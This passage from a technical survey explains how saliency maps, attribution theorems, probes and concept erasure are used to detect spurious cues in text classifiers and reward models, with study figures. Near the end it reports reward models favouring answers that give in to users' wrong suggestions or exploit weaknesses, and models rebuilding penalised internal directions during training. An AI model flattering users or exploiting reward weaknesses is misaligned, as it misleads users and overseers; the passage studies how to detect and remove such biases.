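A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on "politely" can check whether a saliency method highlights the word in texts that contain it. Finding an unsuspected cue is harder, because the developer must happen to look at texts that contain it, notice an odd highlight among the sensible ones, and decide that the highlight shows a fault in the classifier rather than noise. The planted-cue tests of Bastings and colleagues measured only whether the cue's tokens ranked near the top by saliency. Experiments with human readers show how much can go wrong when people have to notice and interpret the highlights.

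The best-known of these experiments used images, so their figures do not carry over directly to norm classifiers. A few smaller studies used text.

### A planted background

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to tell birds from dogs after placing every bird against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network then classified pictures of sky or bamboo alone with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds.

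A saliency method scores each pixel of an image and produces a heat map of the scores. The researchers compared the maps from 15 methods with an ideal map that marks only the background. They used structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Most of the maps marked the background. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two variants of the gradient scored below 0.1. Against a more lenient target, itself partly based on saliency maps, all 15 scored at least 0.78.

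The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw pictures of dogs with the model's predictions and heat maps, and rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The maps came from the gradient, from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image, or from integrated gradients. With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a normal model and 2 for the model that relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, both models got a median of 3.

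Most testers said that the background model's maps did not highlight what they had expected, but their ratings varied widely, and some still recommended the model. They were much more decisive about a model trained on wrong labels, which got median ratings of 1, 2 and 1, but they based those ratings mostly on its predictions, not its maps. A classifier that relies on a spurious cue usually predicts correctly on ordinary data, so testers would not get the same warning from its predictions.

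### When nobody names the cue

In that study, the cue filled the background of every picture. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when the person inspecting a model doesn't know what to look for. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background as cues, each tied to one class. The models classified hand X-rays by bone age, knee X-rays by severity of arthritis, and photos of dogs by breed.

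To test whether a model used a cue, the researchers added the cue to images that the model had put in another class. They called a model spurious if more than 85% of these images moved to the cue's class, and normal if fewer than 10% did so for every cue. The ground truth for judging the explanations therefore came from editing images, as in an invariance test.

They tested three types of explanation:

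- Saliency: the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that passes only positive signals back through the network.
- Concept activation: the user collects examples of a concept, such as images with a hospital tag. The method finds the direction in the hidden states that separates them from other images, and measures how a class's score changes along it.
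- Training-point ranking: the method orders the training images by how much the error on a test image would change if the model had trained without them.

The table gives the average similarities between saliency maps for the bone-age models.

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known tag: spurious model on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
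| Unknown tag: spurious and normal model, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm: normal and spurious model, both on tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm: normal model on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Known blur: spurious model on blurred images, and the ideal map | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The false alarms are the most worrying result. Maps of the normal model, which ignored the tag, marked the tag almost as clearly as maps of the spurious model. For the dog photos, the gradient map's similarity to the ideal map was 0.76 with the normal model and 0.71 with the spurious one. A highlighted tag was therefore very weak evidence that the model used it. Guided backpropagation looked best at finding a known tag but also gave the most false alarms on the X-rays. Earlier work found that methods of this kind produce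 much the same map even if the network's higher layers change, which would explain both results.

The figures for an unknown tag are harder to interpret. When the two models' maps are very similar, someone who sees only untagged images has nothing to notice, and this was clearly true of guided backpropagation. With the other methods, the maps differed. But a developer doesn't normally have a clean version of the model to compare with, and an unusual map of an untagged image doesn't show that the model relies on a tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods reliably reveals an unknown cue. That seems right, although the conclusion depends on the developer's lack of a clean model and the ambiguity of the maps as much as on the numbers.

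Saliency methods failed on blur even when the researchers knew the blur was there. Blur changes the look of a whole region without adding an object, much as formality changes the wording of a whole text.

Concept activation detected the tag and the stripes without raising false alarms on normal models, but it struggled with blur too. It can test only the concepts that a user thinks to collect examples of, and the scores for ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist, did not distinguish a spurious model from a normal one. Training-point ranking worked if the researchers chose a test image with the cue, because more of the top-ranked training images then contained it. If they did not know the cue, the ranking could mislead them, because more of the top-ranked images in a spurious model belonged to the correct class, which looks like a sign of a good model.

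Finally, 200 people rated dog-breed models on the same scale of 1 to 5. About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues and left the other group uninformed. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Normal model, uninformed | Spurious model, uninformed | Normal model, informed | Spurious model, informed |
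|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The explanations had some effect. Uninformed people who saw an explanation gave the spurious model a 3, while those who saw only predictions gave it a 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and people who saw training-point rankings also gave the normal model a 3. Only informed people who saw concept activation explanations rated the spurious model unfavorably.

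### People reading highlighted text

Text has one advantage over images because a highlighted word is already something a person can name and search for. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) tested how much this helps. The researchers planted word cues in film reviews, for example by inserting one of six neutral adjectives into every positive review. Nine graduate students in machine learning and language processing then looked at ten misclassified reviews per method and tried to name the cue. They knew they were looking for specific words and could run the model on their own texts.

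Nine experts identified 31.6% of the cues with integrated gradients and 47.0% with a method that highlights words in the most influential training examples. With a ranking of training examples and no highlights, they identified 3.7% and mostly gave up early. Nine people are too few to establish that the second method is better, but they missed most of the cues with every method, even though they knew what kind of cue to expect.

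The same paper also has the best counterexample to the pessimistic view. The researchers trained a classifier on the Davidson tweets, one of the two datasets used to train the BERT classifiers in the HateCheck study. They summed each token's saliency scores over all misclassified tweets and removed words on a list of hateful terms. The full stop, the colon, "@", "&", "you" and "the" ranked highest, though nobody had listed them as suspects. Masking one of these tokens changed the prediction in 7% to 14% of cases, compared with 1.8% for a random token.

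The combined method also found "white", and masking it changed 33% of predictions. This result is less clear because "trash" was on the same list. In a tweet containing "white trash", masking "white" removes part of an insult, so a changed prediction may be correct.

The researchers succeeded here because they pooled the highlights from many texts, removed the words that ought to matter and checked the rest by editing the texts. The last step is important because a saliency method can itself be biased towards certain tokens. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tests for this with classifiers trained on random strings of tokens such as "table", "the" and a full stop, where neither the type of word nor its position can predict the label. If a method still consistently ranks one type of token highest, the bias comes from the method. The paper discusses methods that favour punctuation, so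 without the masking test, the researchers could not have ruled out that the full stops in the tweets were a false alarm of this kind.

Even a correct highlight can confuse its reader. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025), a simple classifier, which adds up a weight for each word, labelled reviews of Chicago hotels as genuine or fake. It used "Chicago" as a cue because fake reviews tend to name the city. Eight people saw the reviews with the predictive words highlighted. All were confused, and several made up reasons for the highlights that were unrelated to the classifier. They reasoned more about general patterns when each word came with a description, for example that fake reviews often use prominent place names. In a study of 220 people, those who had seen such descriptions were later better at spotting fake reviews unaided than those who had seen only the words.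 However, a language model wrote the descriptions, and they may not describe the classifier accurately.

People are also poor judges of whether an explanation has helped them. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) asked participants to predict a detector's output before and after they saw explanations. Those who saw LIME's highlights became 13% worse at predicting the output, yet participants rated LIME the most useful of the three methods. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed earlier experiments and found that most explanations in a sentiment task added almost nothing to what people could work out without them.

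In the study closest to norm classifiers, a small one by Wang and colleagues, six annotators looked at saliency scores for 48 comments that mention race and rated how far each prediction seemed to depend on racial bias. The researchers compared these ratings with how much the prediction changed when they swapped the racial terms. The correlation was 0.43 for the absolute values of occlusion scores and 0.40 for attention weights, which show how much the model draws on each token. It was only 0.12 for the L2 version of gradient times input, although that method had done well in the automated comparison and the annotators found it the easiest of the six to interpret. The annotators knew in advance that the cue was race, so the experiment tested whether they could confirm a suspected cue, not whether they could discover an unknown one.

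### The impossibility theorem

Some of these failures come from the reader and some from the method. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that an important class of methods, including integrated gradients and the popular method SHAP, can fail even for a perfect reader. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages the change in output that each one makes.

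Both methods have two properties that sound desirable. Let *f* be the model, *x* the input with parts *x*₁ to *x*ₚ, *b* the baseline, and *φ*ⱼ the score of part *j*.

- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output, so *φ*₁ + … + *φ*ₚ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*b*). If there are several baselines, *f*(*b*) is their average output. In the earlier example "He politely stole it", integrated gradients gave scores of 3 and −2, which add up to the sentence's logit of 1, and the logit without either word was 0.
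- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, *f*(*x*) = *f*₁(*x*₁) + … + *f*ₚ(*x*ₚ), then *φ*ⱼ is the score that the method would give *x*ⱼ for *f*ⱼ alone.

The theorem also needs two assumptions. First, the input can vary continuously around its current value, and at least some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour within that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Moderately sized networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, can do this.

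Suppose a user wants to know whether the output stays constant when *x*ⱼ changes a little, or changes by at least some amount *ε*. The user may apply any rule to the scores. Let *A* be the rule's highest false-alarm rate over all models whose output stays constant, and *D* its lowest detection rate over all models whose output changes. The theorem states that

*D* ≤ *A*.

Guessing "it changes" at random 70% of the time, without inspecting the model, gives *D* = *A* = 0.7. So no rule based on these scores is guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

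With a single input, completeness fixes the score at *f*(*x*) − *f*(*b*). For any behaviour near *x*, a rich model class contains models with every possible value at a distant baseline *b*, and so with every possible score. Two models can therefore behave in opposite ways near *x* and get the same score, so no rule based on the score can tell them apart. For more inputs, the proof uses functions that depend on only one of them, and linearity reduces the problem to the single-input case.

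### Two worked cases

Let *t* be the politeness of a text on a scale from 0 to 1, and *f*(*t*) a classifier's score for "acceptable". The baseline has *t* = 0 and the text in question has *t* = 1.

One classifier's score rises with politeness, *t*, up to a moderate level and then falls, because the classifier treats a lot of politeness as sarcasm. This score is a tent function, equal to 2*t* up to *t* = 0.5 and 2 − 2*t* after that. The other classifier's score is min(2*t*, 1), which also rises to 1 at *t* = 0.5 but then stays flat.

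| | Tent function | min(2*t*, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the baseline, *t* = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output for the text, *t* = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Attribution, *f*(1) − *f*(0) | 0 | 1 |
| Slope at *t* = 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Output at *t* = 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 |

Integrated gradients gives the same attributions. For the tent function, the slope is 2 along the first half of the path and −2 along the second, so the average is 0. For the other function, the slope is 2 and then 0, so the average is 1.

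Both attributions correctly measure how much the output changes when politeness goes from 0 to 1, but they don't show the effect of smaller changes. A developer might wrongly conclude from the first classifier's attribution of 0 that politeness doesn't affect it. Making the text slightly less polite raises the classifier's score from 0 to 0.2, and halving the text's politeness raises the score to 1. Small changes in politeness have no effect on the second classifier's score, even though its attribution of 1 suggests that it is sensitive to politeness.

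### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem concerns the worst case over a whole class of models, so trained classifiers may behave better than the models in the proof. But Bilodeau and colleagues give a reason not to rely on this. They analysed a family of very simple functions, *ax*ⁿ − *x* with *a* drawn from a normal distribution, and showed that under certain baselines the attribution has the wrong sign for between 25% and 50% of them.

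They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and used saliency scores to predict whether changing an input by up to 10% of its range would affect the output more than most such changes do. SHAP and integrated gradients almost always did little better than guessing. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. Each input in the image tests was a single pixel, which matters much less to a picture than a word does to a sentence.

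The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients when the change is very small. The gradient then shows whether the change affects the output, so a rule based on it can be right every time. In the worked cases, the gradient gives the correct slopes of −2 and 0. But it can be misleading about larger edits. For min(2*t*, 1), the gradient is 0 even though removing all the politeness lowers the score by 1.

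Another response is to give up one of the two properties. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues that completeness is too restrictive and builds a theory that keeps only linearity. The theorem does not apply to the resulting scores, but this alone does not guarantee that they predict the effects of edits.

The most practical answer is to query the model directly. For a single input, the test tries *n* random values within distance *δ* and reports sensitivity if any of them changes the output. It never raises a false alarm if the output really is constant. If the model's slope never exceeds *L*, the guaranteed detection rate is

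1 − (1 − 2*ε*/(*Lδ*))ⁿ.

With *L* = 1, *δ* = 0.05 and *ε* = 0.01, five queries give a detection rate of about 92%. The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of inputs that the test varies together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 queries for ten inputs. To test one word, a developer can simply delete or replace it in a sample of texts, as in an invariance test, but must already suspect that word.

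A newer theorem, from *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), shows that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A computer has checked the proof. Suppose "please" and "sorry" nearly always occur together. Two equally accurate classifiers may then rely on different words. If retraining switches the model from one word to the other, a faithful ranking has to change too, so a saliency method is not necessarily faulty when its highlight moves between them.

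### Why planted words are easier to find

The theorem applies only to complete and linear methods, so it is consistent with the tests of Bastings and colleagues, in which some methods found planted words almost every time. The gradient norm and LIME, which did best on BERT, are not complete and linear methods. Integrated gradients is both, and its results depended heavily on the baseline, as we would expect from the theorem.

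The tests also posed an easier problem. The relevant change to a single word is usually its removal, and replacing it with a baseline does roughly that. If everything else stays fixed, completeness makes the word's attribution equal to the effect of that replacement. When several words interact, the scores have to divide a total effect among them, and one word's share need not match the effect of removing it. This matters less when a planted token determines the label by itself, because little of the effect is left to divide among the other words.

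The researchers also measured precision on models they knew had learned the cue, in texts they knew contained it. Every ranking puts some token first, and in these texts the planted token was the correct one. The tests therefore could not reveal the false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues found in models that ignored the tag. A developer could check for such false alarms by running the same saliency method on a similar classifier trained without the suspected cue.

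Planted cues may also stand out more than natural ones. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested three tools that describe a language model's hidden states, including sparse autoencoders. These are not saliency methods, but earlier studies had found that such tools help an investigator uncover behaviours deliberately trained into a model. The new study tested them on behaviours that had arisen naturally. An AI agent read a conversation and predicted whether a certain edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone. The researchers suggest that a planted behaviour shows up as content that doesn't belong in the context, whereas the cause of a natural one is often an ordinary part of the prompt.

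In one case, the language model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. The function's parameters were called "max" and "min", although "max" was not the highest number the code could return. When an AI investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 answers. A complete investigation, with 5 to 15 such experiments, costs about $1 to $2.

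## Probes and erasure: is a cue encoded, and is it used?

Some cues are hard to edit. A tester can easily insert "politely" into a sentence, but making a whole comment more formal usually changes its meaning too. Researchers can instead work with the classifier's hidden states. A probe shows whether the hidden states encode a cue, and erasure removes the cue from them to test whether the classifier uses it.

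### Training a probe

A developer wants to know whether a toxicity filter built on BERT has information about identity terms when it makes its decision. The developer collects 2,000 comments, half of which mention an identity group, and runs the filter on all of them. For each comment, the developer saves the final hidden state, a vector *h* of 768 numbers, and a label *z*, which is 1 if the comment mentions a group and 0 if not. The probe is usually a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a mention as

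*p*(*z* = 1) = 1/(1 + *e*^−(*w* · *h* + *b*)).

Training on 1,500 of the comments sets the probe's weights *w* and constant *b* but doesn't change the filter. If the probe then labels 95% of the other 500 comments correctly, where guessing would get 50%, the hidden states very likely encode the cue. The weights also give a direction in hidden-state space along which comments with and without identity terms differ.

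However, a probe can achieve high accuracy partly by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this effect on hidden states from ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT. The real task was to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45, and the word kept that label wherever it occurred. A probe can get these labels right only by memorising them word by word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

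| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network can memorise almost any labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

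*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task the word always has the same label, so the best possible probe simply memorises each word's label. A control is more useful if it matches the shortcut a particular probe could take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe could have scored well just by detecting how far into a model's reasoning a hidden state came from. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among hidden states from the same position and trained control probes on them. All 50 real probes in the main analysis did better than their controls.

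For the toxicity filter, the developer could replace the identity terms with a random list of equally common words. If a probe detects those words just as well, the filter probably keeps no more information about identity terms than about other words.

### Encoding without use

Even a highly selective probe doesn't show that the classifier uses the cue. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentence pairs, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still predicted the tense of new sentences from the models' hidden states with 78% to 83% accuracy, where chance was 50%. Accuracy was 80% to 83% for models trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

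Much of this information came from the models' initial word vectors, which were pretrained on a large amount of text. When the researchers started from random vectors instead, accuracy fell to between 61% and 63%. That is still above chance, so the models also learned some information that their task didn't require.

A simpler experiment by Ravichander and colleagues shows the same thing. The models read two strings of the letters "a" and "b" and had to decide whether both began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a "c" into half of the strings at random. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Models with smaller hidden states encoded it less, perhaps because they had less room for irrelevant information.

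These were small models of older types, but classifiers built on BERT or larger language models probably encode even more unused cues. A probe that fails can be more informative than one that succeeds, because if even a flexible probe cannot find identity terms in the final hidden state, the filter's last layer probably doesn't use them.

### Erasing a direction

Erasure goes a step further by removing the cue from the hidden state and running the rest of the classifier on the result. Let *x* be a hidden state and *v* the cue's direction, scaled to length 1. The product *x* · *v* measures how far *x* extends in that direction, and erasure subtracts that part:

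*x*′ = *x* − (*x* · *v*)*v*.

With two numbers instead of 768, let *x* = (5, 5) and *v* = (0.6, 0.8). Then *x* · *v* = 3 + 4 = 7, and

*x*′ = (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6).

The new vector has no part left along *v*, since 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. If a filter calculates its logit for "toxic" as 0.8*x*₁ − 0.6*x*₂, the logit is 1 before and after erasure, so the filter doesn't use this direction. If another filter's logit is *x*₁, erasure lowers it from 5 to 0.8. In general, erasure changes the logit of a last layer with weights *u* by −(*x* · *v*)(*u* · *v*), which is zero for every text only if *u* has no part along *v*.

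Erasing one direction is often not enough, because several directions can each carry part of the same information. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced iterative null-space projection (INLP) in *Null It Out*. INLP trains a linear probe, erases its direction, and repeats on what is left until no linear probe does better than guessing. They applied it to vectors for words with a strong male or female association. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at separating the two groups fell from 100% to 49.3%. But a small neural network still separated them with 85.0% accuracy, because INLP removes only what a linear probe can find.

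### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to test which grammatical properties BERT relies on to predict words. They erased one property at a time from the final hidden states and measured how much accuracy fell.

Any damage to a hidden state can lower accuracy, so they also removed the same number of random directions. If this lowers accuracy as much as erasing the property does, the experiment gives no evidence that BERT uses the property. BERT's accuracy before any removal was about 94%, because the words it had to predict were visible in the input.

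| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (%) | Word accuracy, random removal (%) | Word accuracy, property erased (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation between words | 738 | 76.0 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 93.8 | 94.2 |

Part of speech gave the clearest result. Erasing it lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing equally many random directions lowered it by less than 5. Probes easily detected the starts of phrases, but erasing this information did not lower accuracy, so BERT encoded it without using it in that test. When the words were hidden, as in BERT's original training, erasing phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with about 0.3 for random removal. Whether a model uses a property can therefore depend on its task.

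The result for grammatical relations is much weaker evidence than the drop to 7.1% suggests, because INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions and removing random dimensions did nearly as much damage.

Elazar and colleagues used another control to check whether erasure had removed more than the property. They gave the correct property labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. Word accuracy recovered fully for part of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had probably destroyed other information too.

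### LEACE and what it guarantees

Later methods remove far less. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that projecting out a single direction, the difference between the two groups' average vectors, hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the other relations between word vectors less.

*LEACE* (2023) explains why averages are enough. It proves that no linear classifier can predict a cue better than a constant guess if and only if the average hidden state is the same for every value of the cue. The method it introduces, also called LEACE, makes these averages equal with the smallest possible average change to the hidden states:

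*x*′ = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − *μ*).

Here *μ* is the average hidden state. The matrix *W* rescales the space so that the hidden states vary equally in all directions. *P* picks out the part that correlates with the cue, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a cue that is either present or absent, the erasure removes at most one direction.

The guarantee covers only linear readers. If one number in the hidden state is 2 or −2, equally often, for comments with an identity term and always 0 for the rest, both averages are 0 and LEACE has nothing to remove. But a program that checks whether the number is more than 1 away from zero would detect the identity terms every time. This matters if the developer erases a cue from an early layer, because the later layers are not linear and may recover it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that even a linear score can rank texts partly by the cue after the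 averages match.

The choice of erasure method can change the conclusion about whether a model uses a cue. *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment across BERT's layers and removed 17 dimensions where INLP had removed 360. Erasure did the most damage at layer 6 with INLP, but at layer 11 with LEACE. In a larger test, the paper erased parts of speech from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with an older method, while random erasure left it at 0.69. The older method would have greatly exaggerated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

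Erasing a cue doesn't guarantee a fair classifier either. In a test on short biographies, researchers erased gender from the BERT hidden states that a classifier used to predict each person's profession. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the erased hidden states raised the gap to 0.158. One likely reason is that erasure equalises the averages across the whole dataset but not within each profession, so gender may still be detectable among nurses, for example. LEACE was also a fairly weak repair for the toxicity classifier in *UNMASK*.

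### When the cue and the norm are correlated

When accuracy falls after erasure, amnesic probing attributes the fall to the cue, which assumes that erasure removed only the cue. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) showed in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this assumption can fail when the cue correlates with the label, as spurious cues always do.

A probe learns anything that helps it predict the cue. If toxic comments mention identity groups more often than harmless ones do, insults help to predict identity terms, so the probe gives insults some weight. Kumar and colleagues proved that this can happen even when the identity terms alone are enough for perfect accuracy.

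Their proof concerns probes that maximise the margin, the distance between the probe's boundary and the nearest examples. The cue is hardest to read in these examples. If the presence of insults happens to separate just these few examples correctly, giving insults some weight moves the examples further from the boundary. The probe with the largest margin therefore mixes the direction for the cue with the direction for insults. Logistic regression approaches the same solution if it trains for long enough on data that a linear boundary can separate.

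In a small example, a hidden state has two numbers. The first is positive if the comment mentions an identity group, and the second is positive if the comment is insulting. A filter flags a comment whenever the second number is above 0, so it ignores identity. The correct identity direction is (1, 0), but the correlation between identity mentions and insults leads the probe to (0.8, 0.6). The table shows how erasing the probe's direction affects two harmless comments.

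| | With an identity term | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state *x* | (2, −1) | (−2, −1) |
| *x* · *v* | 1.0 | −2.2 |
| Hidden state after erasure | (1.2, −1.6) | (−0.24, 0.32) |
| Filter's decision before erasure | Harmless | Harmless |
| Filter's decision after erasure | Harmless | Toxic |

Erasure has made the filter depend on identity when it didn't before. It has also introduced an error, which would count in amnesic probing as evidence that the filter had used identity terms all along.

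To see whether this happens in practice, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on examples that all had the same value of the cue, so the classifiers could not have learned it. Applying INLP should then have left their accuracy unchanged. When the task was to detect contradictions between sentences and the cue was the presence of negation words, accuracy fell to chance at every nonzero level of correlation between the cue and the label in the data used for INLP. On two tasks with tweets, where the cues were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%.

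Stopping INLP early is not safe. In an artificial task with sentence length as the cue, the researchers stopped INLP when accuracy began to drop. When the cue matched the label in 80% of examples, changing sentence length after erasure moved the classifier's probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before erasure.

The random-direction control doesn't catch this error. A few random directions out of 768 will barely overlap with the one that represents insults, so removing them does little damage. Erasing the probe's direction does much more damage, so the filter seems to use identity terms even if it doesn't.

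LEACE has a related problem, even though it doesn't train a probe. In the invented "politely" dataset, suppose one number in the hidden state records whether the word is present, and another is 1 if the deed is acceptable and −1 if it is unacceptable. The deed number averages 0.82 in descriptions with "politely" and −0.23 in the others. To make the averages equal, LEACE subtracts 0.82 from the first group and adds 0.23 to the second. A classifier that judges only the deed would then score an acceptable deed at 0.18 with the word and 1.23 without it.

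### Balanced data and better controls

A fairly simple partial solution is to balance the data before looking for the cue's direction. If acceptable and unacceptable descriptions are equally common with and without "politely", the deed averages 0 in both groups and LEACE does not erase it. Ravfogel and colleagues had already used a form of balancing in 2020, training the gender probe in each round on people from a single profession so that it could not use profession to predict gender. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* likewise distinguishes erasing a cue across a whole dataset from erasing it within each task label. It also discusses SPLINCE, a method that hides the cue from linear classifiers while preserving the covariance between the hidden states and the task label.

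Balancing can leave very little data. Only 20 descriptions in the "politely" dataset are polite and unacceptable, so a balanced sample without repeats would contain 80 texts, which is few for finding a direction in 768 dimensions. Balancing also removes only the correlations that the developer knows about. If the polite descriptions are mostly about school, the direction may still include that topic.

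Kumar and colleagues recommend first trying any erasure method on a clean classifier, meaning one that cannot use the cue. If erasure changes the clean classifier as much as the one under test, the result is no evidence of use. They also propose a spuriousness score based on accuracy in the examples that go against the usual pattern, such as polite but unacceptable acts:

score = |1 − (accuracy of the classifier)/(accuracy of a clean classifier)|.

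If the classifier gets 60% of these examples right and a clean one gets 80%, the score is 0.25. In the artificial task, this score correlated at 0.83 with the effect of directly editing the cue. Calculating the score requires labels for the cue but no access to hidden states, so researchers can use it as an independent check on the conclusion of an erasure experiment.

### Erasing cues from reward models

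*One Bias After Another* tests erasure on five reward models. To find a direction for length, it takes correct solutions to school mathematics problems, uses a language model to write much longer versions, and subtracts the average hidden state of the short solutions from that of the long ones. Both versions are correct, so correctness could not easily affect the direction. The critique by Kumar and colleagues calls for this kind of balancing.

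They then measured how often each reward model scored a correct solution higher than an incorrect one, before and after erasing the direction. An unbiased model should do this equally often whether the correct solution is short or long.

| Reward model | Short solutions, before → after (%) | Long solutions, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
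| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

DeBERTa, the oldest model, seemed good at recognising long correct solutions, but this was almost entirely because it preferred long solutions. The newer models were biased against long solutions, probably because their developers had overcorrected for the preference for long answers. Erasing the direction reduced this bias without harming accuracy on short solutions, which is good evidence that these models used it. The effect on Skywork-Llama-8B was too small to be statistically significant.

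Erasure also worked well for expressions of uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers had lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. After erasure, the penalty was between −3.6 and 1.8 points.

Erasure failed for agreement with the user. Before erasure, on one set of questions, AllenAI-Llama-8B gave in to a user's wrong suggestion on 55.4% of the questions it could otherwise answer correctly. Erasure lowered this only to 52.4%, but it cut the share of the model's mistakes that a correct suggestion fixed from 78.0% to 19.6%. Linear probes had trouble distinguishing agreement with correct suggestions from agreement with wrong ones, so the two seem to share a direction, and erasing one also erases the other.

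The researchers ran the models on RewardBench2 to check whether erasing the cues had damaged other abilities. Average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after they erased length and did not change after they erased uncertainty. But they could have missed the most serious damage without the separate test of helpful agreement, so a developer should test the abilities closest to the cue as well as overall accuracy.

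A reward model's last step is usually linear, which makes erasure there very simple. If the reward is *w* · *h*, then

*w* · (*h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*) = (*w* − (*w* · *v*)*v*) · *h*,

so the developer can change the weights once instead of every hidden state. *HARVE* (2026) edits the weights in this way. It estimates each direction from examples in which the reward model preferred an answer that exploits a weakness over a better answer, and checks the result on other categories of exploit. This check is important because the two answers also differ in quality, so the direction may include something the model needs.

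*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* identifies the individual neurons whose values correlate most strongly with length and four other cues, and holds them at their median values. For the reward model FsfairX, this raised accuracy only from 77.9% to 78.0% on pairs in which the better answer was shorter. A simple length penalty raised it to 85.1%, but lowered accuracy on pairs in which the better answer was longer. Neurons that correlate with a cue may have little influence on the reward, or other neurons may carry the same information.

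Erasure is less reliable if the model keeps training. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that when training penalises a spurious direction, the model can rebuild the same information in other directions. In an experiment on harmlessness, the direction rotated by up to 62 degrees. Researchers can refit LEACE during training to address this, but in an artificial task with a linear output layer, repeated refits also erased the information the model was supposed to use, until its accuracy fell to chance.

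## Locating and ablating features with sparse autoencoders

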